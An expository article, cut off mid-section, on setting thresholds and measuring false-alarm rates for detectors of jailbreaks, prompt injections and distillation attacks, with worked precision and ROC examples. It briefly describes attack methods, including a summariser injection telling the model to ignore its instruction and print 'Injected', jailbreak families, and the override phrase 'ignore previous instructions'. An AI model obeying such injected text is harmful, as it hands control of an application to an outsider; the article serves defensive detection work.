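# Calibrating the false-alarm rate of detectors for attacks on AI systems

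## What an attack detector does and how its errors are counted

An attack detector is a program that scores an input to an AI system, or a whole conversation with one, for signs of an attack. Companies that offer large language models (programs that generate text in reply to written instructions) run such detectors alongside the model. When a score passes a fixed limit, called the threshold, the detector raises an alert, and the company refuses the request, withholds a document or passes the case to a human reviewer. Almost everything a detector scores is harmless, so its usefulness depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that raise an alert. Calibrating that rate means setting the threshold so that the rate meets a target. This is hard because the target is usually very small and the available examples rarely resemble the traffic the detector sees in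 use.

### The attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid. Jailbreak methods look very different from one another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, including requests with an optimised string of characters at the end, requests in Zulu, persuasive paraphrases and requests split into smaller parts.

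Prompt injection instead targets an application built on a model, such as a summariser. The application joins its own instruction to a piece of text and sends both to the model, which cannot reliably distinguish them. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summariser that receives the Declaration of Independence with two short added sentences telling the model to ignore its instruction and print the word "Injected". The model prints it. The output breaks no safety rule, but the attacker has taken over the application. An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the prompt and indirect when it sits in third-party content. Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are models that search email, read web pages or make payments on a user's behalf. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists calendar entries, product reviews and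 table cells among the places where an outsider can leave such text.

Jacob and colleagues call a query benign if it contains no prompt injection, even if it is toxic or breaks the provider's rules in some other way. By that definition, an injection detector that flags a jailbreak has raised a false alarm. "Harmless" always means free of the particular attack the detector is meant to catch.

The last attack needs no unusual prompt. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and developers routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. Anthropic reserves the term "distillation attacks" for covert, large-scale campaigns to copy someone else's models (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI laboratories (*Detecting and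 preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). A single request in such a campaign can look like ordinary work. OpenAI points out that a model trained on many benign coding answers may pick up skills that are also useful for cyberattacks (*Combatting adversarial distillation*).

### Four kinds of detector

Keyword rules are the simplest attack detectors. They compare text with a list of patterns and return a match or a score. The baseline system in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has 26 detectors, mainly regular expressions (search patterns for text), and a scan threshold of 0.7. Because these rules respond to wording, an article about prompt injection can trigger them as easily as an attack can.

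A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained further on labelled attacks and harmless texts. It reads text and returns a number between 0 and 1, nominally the probability of an attack. The fifteen that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Most have an input limit of between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer document must be truncated or split into segments, with the highest segment score used as the score for the whole document.

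The third kind of detector asks a general-purpose language model a written question, such as whether a text tries to make the assistant do something that its user did not ask for. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read the verdict from the model's reply, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Liu obtained a score from the same kind of detector by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as its first word. The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), four versions of the question moved one model's detection rate for indirect injections from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. Even a detector that gives a score may leave little room to adjust the threshold. One guard model in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which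 reasons in text before its verdict, gave 99.8% of items a score of 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its detection rate fell to about a tenth of its original value.

Probes take in no text. As a language model processes each token it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small formula that turns these into a score. In the simplest case

score = σ(w·x + b),

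where x is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights that training has fixed, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Since the protected model has to compute its activations anyway, the extra cost is tiny. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put it at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, against some 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. A probe of this sort returns a score at every token, and one stray spike could condemn a long and innocent reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens in training and used a running average in operation.

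### From score to alert

In an example from Liu, a user asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." Before the agent reads the record, a fine-tuned classifier named PIGuard gives it a score of 1.00, above the default threshold of 0.5. The detector raises an alert, the software drops the harmless record, and the agent cannot finish the task.

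Tehabsim and colleagues write the rule as D(x) = 1 if s(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise, where s(x) is the score of item x and τ is the threshold. Moving τ changes how many items raise an alert but not how they are ranked. Ranking the password message below a real injection requires a different detector or different input to it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates the question of how well the scores rank attacks above harmless prompts from the question of which decisions follow from a given threshold.

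### The two-by-two table

Each item is either an attack or harmless, and a detector either flags it or does not. Suppose a detector scores 10,000 items, 10 of which are attacks, and flags 8 of the attacks along with 100 harmless items.

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 8 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 108 |
| No alert | 2 (false negatives) | 9,890 (true negatives) | 9,892 |
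| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

All the rates come from dividing one cell or total by another.

| Rate | Other names | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | prevalence | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Detection rate | true-positive rate (TPR), recall | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | false-positive rate (FPR) | 100 ÷ 9,990 | 1.0% |
| Precision | | 8 ÷ 108 | 7.4% |
| Flag rate | | 108 ÷ 10,000 | 1.08% |

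The detector's false-alarm rate is 1%, yet 92.6% of its alerts that day are false. The first figure divides the 100 false alarms by the number of harmless items, and the second divides them by the number of alerts. They are far apart because harmless items outnumber attacks by 999 to one. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) defines the error rates as conditional probabilities. With I for an intrusion and A for an alert, the detection rate is Pr(A | I) and the false-alarm rate is Pr(A | not I). Precision is Pr(I | A), the probability of an attack given an alert, which is what an investigator looking at an alert wants to know. A 1% false-alarm rate therefore doesn't mean that 99 alerts in 100 are real.

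Accuracy, the share of all items the detector gets right, is even less useful. Here it is 98.98%, while a detector that never raised an alert would reach 99.9%.

The flag rate has one practical advantage, which is that anybody can count it without knowing which items were attacks. It mixes both kinds of alert:

flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

When attacks are rare, the first term is small and the flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate, as with 1.08% and 1.0% in the table. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for their final system on a month of live traffic, meaning that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. So at most 5 in 10,000 queries were false alarms, regardless of how many of the flagged queries were real attacks.

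### Two meanings of calibration

"Calibration" can mean two things here, and a detector can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. Threshold calibration sets the threshold so that the false-alarm rate meets a target. Probability calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, about 90% of items scored 0.9 are attacks.

Suppose the operator of the detector in the table set its threshold at 0.97 because 1% of harmless items score higher. The threshold works as intended, since 100 of the 9,990 harmless items raised an alert. But all 108 flagged items scored above 0.97, so if the scores were probabilities, about 105 or more of those items would be attacks, and only 8 are. The operator can rely on the alert rule but should not read a score of 0.97 as a 97% chance of an attack.

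The usual measure of probability calibration is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap, across groups of items with similar scores, between a group's average score and its actual share of attacks, with each group weighted by its size. Good detectors often do badly on such measures. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best guard models at telling safe from unsafe text, but their confidence scores were less reliable than a weaker model's. This can be easy to fix. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a label-only guard's error fell from 4.3% to 1.5% after its developers rescaled all its raw scores by a single constant. Such rescaling keeps the items in the same order, so the same items raise alerts if the threshold is moved to match.

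A low calibration error can also mislead, as Biswas (2026) showed in *Confidently Wrong* with three released injection detectors. Biswas calibrated each detector's threshold to a 1% target, setting it at the score that 99% of harmless prompts in one collection stayed below, and then tried other kinds of attack. On scams and misinformation hidden in emails and tables, a detector from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family had a calibration error of 0.062 over all items, which looks respectable. On the attacks alone the figure was 0.907, which means that the average attack scored about 0.09. The overall error was low because the test set held 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even a program that scored every item 0 would have had an overall error of only 0.072. The attacks-only figure is not strictly a calibration error, since even perfectly calibrated scores would put some attacks below 1. But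 it shows a failure hidden by the overall figure, which is that the detector gave most of these attacks scores that an operator would take to mean they were almost certainly safe.

### The unit of counting

Every rate above is calculated over a number of items, so the item has to be defined. It may be a prompt, a document, an exchange (a prompt together with the model's reply), a session of many exchanges, or a user. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026) it is a web page. Cunningham and colleagues label whole exchanges, and count an exchange as flagged if the detector flags any point in the reply. For indirect injection, Biswas insists on scoring the instruction together with the document around it, because scoring the instruction alone measures something else.

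A detector's false-alarm and detection rates depend on whether they are counted per prompt or per session. If a detector raises 10 false alarms across 100 harmless sessions of 10 prompts each, its false-alarm rate is 1% per prompt. The rate per session is 10% if the alarms fall in ten different sessions, but 1% if they all fall in one, perhaps because its user keeps quoting an article about jailbreaks. If an attacker sends five jailbreaks in a session and the detector flags one, its detection rate is 20% per prompt and 100% per session. A formula links the two kinds of rate when the checks are independent, but real false alarms tend to cluster.

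Liu's measurements show both effects. He replayed 97 simulated agent tasks with no attack in them, which produced 339 tool outputs, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. One version of a ProtectAI detector flagged 3.5% of the outputs and blocked 12.4% of the tasks. Its successor flagged 30.1% and blocked 69.1%. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, but blocked only 53.6% of the tasks because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer of them. Which of the last two detectors does better therefore depends on whether false alarms are counted per output or per task.

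The choice of unit also changes the base rate, which Pendleton and colleagues treat as a separate trap from the choice between counting network packets and whole connections. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models that involved 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. If a provider had a million users who each sent 100 requests in the same period, an attack of that size would make 0.4% of users attackers but only 0.016% of requests attacks. Counting by user suits mass querying better because the evidence lies in the pattern across requests. However, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies deliberately spread their operations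 over several providers and access routes so that no single provider has the whole pattern in its logs.

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without a unit. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of its safeguards against distillation at less than 0.1%. At 0.1% per account, one honest customer in a thousand would ever get a false alarm. At 0.1% per request, a business that sends 1,000 requests a day would get about one false alarm a day.

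## How rare attacks are and what that makes an alert worth

A detector with a well-chosen unit and a known false-alarm rate can still raise alerts that are nearly all false, because precision also depends on the base rate of attacks.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the probability of an alert given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alert. Among N items, a detector raises N × base rate × TPR alerts on attacks and N × (1 − base rate) × FPR alerts on harmless items. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives the precision, and N cancels:

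precision = base rate × TPR / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR).

For the earlier table of 10,000 items, the formula gives 0.0008 ÷ (0.0008 + 0.00999), or 7.4%.

Half the alerts are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal. If attacks are rare, 1 − base rate is almost 1, so the condition becomes

FPR ≈ base rate × TPR.

If one item in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.09% before an alert is as likely to be real as false. At ten times that rate, about one alert in 11 is real, and at a hundred times, about one in 101. The table gives the precision of a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

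| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.89% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.89% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.89% |

The values repeat along the diagonals because, for rare attacks, only the ratio of the base rate to the false-alarm rate matters. If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall tenfold for an alert to be worth as much. Raising the detection rate helps far less, because going from 90% to 100% adds one real alert to every nine, whereas false-alarm rates can differ between detectors by a factor of a thousand. The formula treats each alert separately, but a second alert about the same session starts from a higher probability of an attack than the first.

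Researchers who test detectors on attack-heavy datasets can miss this. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two small language models to detect prompt injections. Both had an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, above 0.98 on held-out prompts. They then calculated precision for other traffic mixtures without changing the detectors or thresholds. With 90 harmless prompts to every 10 injections, the better detector's precision was 89.3%. It fell to 43.1% at 99 to 1 and to 7.0% at 999 to 1, the mixture they call realistic. The other detector's precision fell from 81.3% to 3.8% over the same range. F1 also depends on the test mixture because it includes precision. At 999 to 1, the better detector's F1 would be only about 0.13, assuming it still caught about 98% of injections.

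### Where the argument comes from

Computer security researchers first applied this argument to intrusion detection, the automated search of computer and network records for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

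Axelsson then imagined a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day, its computers write about a million audit records, which are log entries of what users and programs do. If the site suffers two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, 20 of the million records belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. At a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% are real.

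A detector with a higher false-alarm rate has much lower precision. Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day. At most two alarms a day are real, so the precision is about 2%. Axelsson expected the site's one security officer to start ignoring alarms long before precision fell that low. Events that raise no alarm are almost always harmless, but the lack of an alarm adds little information. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 99.9994% of the events that raise no alarm are harmless, compared with 99.998% of all events.

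In the longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published test results with this target. Several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. At the assumed base rate, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few systems came close to the target, including the best entry in an evaluation for DARPA, the American defence research agency. Axelsson doubted that this result would hold at real sites, because he suspected that the harmless background traffic had varied too little between training and testing to cause many false alarms.

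Axelsson called the base rate subjective and asked for measurements. The target false-alarm rate depends on it. If a site had 200 intrusions a day instead of two, and its detector caught every intrusion with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the base rate to fall instead, because faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

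Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found little progress in two decades. By this account, most research systems that look for unusual behaviour still had false-alarm rates around 1 in 100, and very few reached 1 in 1,000. Erbacher also estimated how many analysts such rates would require. A network that received 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011, would take in about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raised false alarms, there would be about 442,700 false alarms an hour. With each analyst handling 12 alerts an hour, a single tool would require about 36,900 analysts on every shift.

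Much of the scale comes from counting packets, and Erbacher concedes that whole sessions are less of a problem. The calculation also assumes that a person examines every alert. Erbacher objects that nobody has validated the claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. Erbacher also found that papers use "false alarm rate" for different quantities, including FP ÷ (TP + FP), which is one minus precision.

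### Prompt injections on the open web

Researchers have measured base rates for at least one kind of attack on AI systems. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, because they judged trained classifiers too expensive at that scale. They found the phrases on 20,350 pages.

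To weed out tutorials and news stories, the researchers went on to validate the matches:

1. They accepted any match in an HTTP header, the technical fields a server sends before the page itself, because ordinary headers contain no such phrases.
2. They grouped the remaining matches by phrase, surrounding text and position, and inspected 1,000 random groups to learn which harmless kinds recur.
3. They gave the same label to matches that shared the surrounding page code, URL parameters and page topic with an inspected one.
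4. They sorted the unresolved cases by domain and topic and opened representative pages in a browser.
5. They gave priority to text that the page concealed, for instance with a near-zero font size.
6. They read whatever was left one by one.

The classification depended on whether the text worked as an instruction to a model or only quoted or described one. Two reviewers split the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. Steps 1 and 3 label many matches without anyone reading them, so any errors in those rules would affect the totals.

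The researchers confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million, which they treat as a lower bound. A phrase list misses heavily disguised injections and those in other languages, and nobody checked pages that matched no phrase. The crawl also omits much of the content behind logins. But operators concerned with a narrower kind of attack may face a much lower base rate. Of the 15,387 injections that the team confirmed in Common Crawl and two smaller sources, only 13, on ten pages, tried to extract data. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million. Thousands of the other injections were meant to protect the site, for example by forbidding AI systems to train on its text. The base rate therefore depends on whether such notices count as attacks.

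Suppose an operator runs a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% over the same 1.2 billion pages, and the 9,676 confirmed pages are the only ones with injections. The detector flags about 8,700 of them and about 12 million harmless pages, so roughly one alert in 1,400 is real.

The crude phrase list was far more precise. Of the 20,350 pages it matched, 48% held an injection. The 10,674 false matches amount to about 9 in a million pages, close to the 8 in a million that were confirmed injections. By the rule of thumb, precision is near one half when these two rates are about equal. Injections that the phrases missed don't affect this precision, because both numbers count only pages that matched. To equal it, the detector with the 90% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 8 in a million, roughly 1,250 times lower than its 1%. The phrase list's detection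 rate is unknown and may be poor.

Google met the same difficulty in its own search of Common Crawl, which it reported in April 2026. Its early searches returned mostly harmless text, such as research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore followed its search for common phrases with two checks. Its Gemini model judged the intent of each match and whether the text looked out of place in the document, and human reviewers then examined the results. Much of what remained was pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. Google saw only a few attempts at data theft, and they were unsophisticated. Both searches began with well-known phrases, so they agree on how such phrases occur on the web but don't measure how many subtler injections exist.

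### Other channels and other times

A rate for the public web does not apply to a hiring platform. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that Duke University and its partners studied 200,000 résumés from a popular hiring platform and found hidden instructions meant to trick applicant-filtering software in at least 1% of them. According to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, the staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, while the hiring platform Greenhouse puts the share at 1%. Hidden text is not always an instruction to a model, so the two companies may be counting different things.

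Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, has an even higher rate. Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) counts 506 injections among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over three days, or 2.2%. One actor made 61% of the API injection attempts, which are one class of these injections, so the share of accounts that attack may be much smaller than the share of posts that contain attacks.

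For public chatbots, the flag rate limits how high the base rate can be, because base rate × TPR cannot exceed the flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues' final system had a flag rate of 0.05%, so if it caught at least half of the jailbreaks it was built to stop, those jailbreaks made up at most 0.1% of the traffic. None of these counts covers private email. In a red-team exercise, where testers attack a system on purpose, the organisers choose the base rate. The next table applies the same detector, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, to each channel.

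| Channel | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Open web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 8 in a million | 0.07% |
| Public chatbot (ceiling derived above) | at most 0.1% | at most 8.3% |
| Résumés (Kingery) | 1% | 48% |
| Moltbook posts and comments (Simula) | 2.2% | 67% |
| Red-team exercise, half attacks | 50% | 99% |

The table uses the same false-alarm rate for every channel to isolate the effect of the base rate. In practice the false-alarm rate would also differ between channels, because résumés and web pages contain different harmless text. With the same detector and threshold, an alert is almost certainly correct in a red-team exercise but almost certainly a false alarm on the open web.

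Precision depends on the base rate, which operators seldom know precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and separately for actions whose base rates differ. It also suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points, which can raise the effective base rate. Suppose that an agent handles a million interactions, 10,000 of them payments, and that 90 of the 100 attacks are aimed at payments. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of benign interactions, checking everything yields 90 real alerts among about 10,090, a precision of 0.9%. Checking only payments yields 81 real alerts among about 180, a precision of 45%. The operator detects nine fewer attacks and avoids about 9,900 false alarms. The gain in precision disappears if attacks are no more common among payments than among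 other interactions.

Base rates also change over time. Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more detections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. The same percentage increase in the web example would raise precision from one real alert in 1,400 to about one in 1,050. If the base rate rose by 32% every three months, it would triple in a year, and still only about one alert in 450 would be real. The mixture on Moltbook changed within days. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that experimentation and manipulation dominated at first, and that spam and cryptocurrency content increased later.

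Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages in their sample and found the injection already present in 93% of the copies from three months earlier, 77% from six months and 66% from a year. These percentages can rise toward the present even if injections are not becoming more common, because pages that dropped their injections before October 2025 never entered the sample.

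### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

Labelling enough traffic to count rare attacks is expensive, so operators may hope to read the base rate off the alerts. The flag rate can be rewritten as

flag rate = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR),

which rearranges to

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to correct disease counts for test errors. For the earlier table of 10,000 items, with a flag rate of 1.08%, a false-alarm rate of 1.001% and a detection rate of 80%, it gives the correct attack rate, 0.1%.

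Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flag rate makes the estimate very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. In the web example, the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 1.0007% of pages, and only 0.0007 percentage points of that come from injections. An operator who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.99% would estimate about 120 injections per million pages, fifteen times the true number, while one who believes it is 1.01% would estimate about minus 104.

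Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula for the resulting uncertainty. With f for the flag rate among n items, p for the estimated base rate, and m labelled attacks and r labelled harmless items from which the operator estimated TPR and FPR, the variance is

[f(1 − f)/n + TPR(1 − TPR)p²/m + FPR(1 − FPR)(1 − p)²/r] / (TPR − FPR)².

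When attacks are rare, p² makes the middle term negligible. A provider with heavy traffic has a very large n, which makes the term with f negligible too. The remaining term comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, which more traffic does not reduce. To bring the standard error down to even the web's base rate, 8 in a million, the operator of this detector would need nearly 200 million labelled harmless pages.

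Edwards and colleagues show the effect at a much higher prevalence. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate validation study, 208 of 221 infected people and 1 of 32 uninfected people had tested positive. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a prevalence of zero. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study.

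If the flag rate falls below the assumed false-alarm rate, the estimate is negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this after using a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model had wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so the paper sets the corrected share of similar pairs to zero whenever the flag rate is below 3.2%. For attacks, a zero obtained this way means only that they are too rare for the method to detect.

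A detector that misses most attacks creates a different problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged the conversations of transaction agents and caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a base rate from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* adds that any positive flag rate from such a detector undercounts the truth, but this holds only when false alarms are negligible. On web pages, false alarms would make the 90%/1% detector's flag rate overstate the injection rate more than a thousandfold.

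Confirming the alerts by hand avoids the subtraction, because

base rate = flag rate × precision / TPR.

In Common Crawl, the phrase list flagged 17 pages in a million, and 48% of those held an injection, so it correctly flagged about 8 pages in a million. Dividing by the detection rate (TPR) gives the base rate, which is 8 in a million if the phrases caught every injection and 80 in a million if they caught a tenth. An operator can measure precision from a few hundred labelled alerts. The detection rate is harder to measure because the missed attacks are among the items nobody has examined.

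## Reading a ROC curve when false alarms must be rare

Precision depends on both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and an operator cannot set the two separately. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless items. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows every pair of rates that a detector can achieve. Many comparisons of attack detectors summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. The AUROC can be close to its maximum of 1 even if the detector catches almost no attacks at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

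### Drawing the curve by hand

Suppose detector A has scored four attacks and six harmless items, including an article about prompt injection. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, with the rates that result from placing the threshold just below each score.

| Score | Item | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | harmless (the article) | 17% | 0% |
| 0.95 | attack | 17% | 25% |
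| 0.91 | attack | 17% | 50% |
| 0.88 | attack | 17% | 75% |
| 0.70 | harmless | 33% | 75% |
| 0.62 | attack | 33% | 100% |
| 0.40 | harmless | 50% | 100% |
| 0.31 | harmless | 67% | 100% |
| 0.15 | harmless | 83% | 100% |
| 0.06 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

A threshold above 0.98 flags nothing, so the curve starts at zero on both axes. As the threshold moves down the list, the curve rises by a quarter for each attack it passes and moves right by a sixth for each harmless item, until every item raises an alert.

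Each harmless item adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is one sixth wide and as high as the share of attacks that scored above that item. The heights are 0, 0.75, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an AUROC of 4.75 ÷ 6, or 0.79. Counting pairs gives the same result. Four attacks and six harmless items form 24 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 19 of them. In general, for a random attack and a random harmless item,

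AUROC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal).

Random scores give 0.5.

Detector B ranks three attacks first, then five harmless items, then the fourth attack and the last harmless item. Like A, it gets 19 of the 24 pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.79. But B catches three of the four attacks without a false alarm, while A flags the article before it catches any attack.

When attacks are rare, an operator needs only the left edge of the plot, where the false-alarm rate is low. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 1, false-alarm rates between 0 and 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches no attacks at those rates can therefore still have an AUROC of 0.99. A detector that catches 30% of attacks with no false alarms and ranks the rest at random has an AUROC of only 0.65, but would be far more useful to this operator.

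### How the low-FPR standard spread

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument about a different problem, membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. A membership inference method is also a detector, but it detects training examples instead of attacks. A false positive is an example it wrongly labels as training data.

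Their test case was a simple method that uses the model's loss, a measure of its error on an example. Models tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on, so the method treats low loss as a sign of membership. On an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures, with another 25,000 held out, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, and the method did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Its accuracy came from recognising pictures the model had not trained on, which is of little use to someone who wants to identify members.

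Carlini and colleagues argued that more than half of a typical AUROC comes from false-positive rates above 50%, which have no practical relevance. They recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes. They noted that many areas of computer security already worked this way. Their method, LiRA, identified ten times as many members as earlier methods at low false-positive rates, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still says it is widely regarded as the best method of its kind in that range. Liu cites the 2021 paper when arguing for testing attack detectors at low false-alarm rates, as do Tehabsim and colleagues.

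### Other summaries of the curve

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate suits an operator who has already chosen a target, but a small change in the target may give a very different number. A ROC curve with a logarithmic false-alarm axis shows the detection rates at nearby targets. If the axis runs from 0.01% to 100%, the rates below 1% fill half its width, compared with a hundredth on a linear axis. The number of harmless test items limits how far left the curve can go. With 500 of them, the smallest measurable rate above zero is 0.2%.

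Partial area is the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum false-alarm rate. D. K. McClish analysed it for medical decisions in 1989. Dividing it by that maximum rate gives the average detection rate over the range. For false-alarm rates up to one third, the average is 37.5% for detector A and 75% for detector B, although both have the same AUROC. Partial area is useful when the operator knows the highest acceptable false-alarm rate but not the exact target. Because it averages over the range, it can still hide a sudden jump in the detection rate.

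A precision–recall curve plots precision, the share of alerts that are real, against the detection rate. This is directly useful to an operator, but the curve changes with the mix of attacks and harmless items in the test set. With the threshold just below 0.88, detector A raises four alerts, three of them real. If the test set held 600 harmless items with the same spread of scores, 100 would cause false alarms and precision would fall from 75% to 2.9%, while the ROC curve would stay the same. Carlini and colleagues preferred ROC curves for this reason, since the share of members in a population is often unknown. A precision–recall curve is a good guide only if the test mix matches the traffic or the curve has been recalculated for the expected base rate.

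Test sets for attack detectors seldom have the same share of attacks as real traffic. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, one test set held 109 attacks and 40 harmless prompts. A simple word-frequency model had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.954 on it, but random scores would give about 0.73. A high share of attacks also raises F1. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their own company's detector on 12,111 items from 16 public benchmarks, and their chance-level figures imply that about 73% of the items were attacks. The threshold with the highest F1, 98.7%, had a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, while a stricter threshold had a false-alarm rate of 1.0% and an F1 of 97.4%. Because most of the items were attacks, choosing the threshold by F1 would mean accepting about four times as many false alarms.

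### Twelve jailbreak families and a 1% target

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how far AUROC misleads for jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state. They ran four such detectors:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, and scores how unusual the resulting pattern is.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which show how training on it would change the model's weights, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
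- HiddenDetect looks for activations related to refusal.
- A linear probe learns to separate the same 1,600 reference prompts.

One baseline, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and measures how improbable stretches of it are to a language model.

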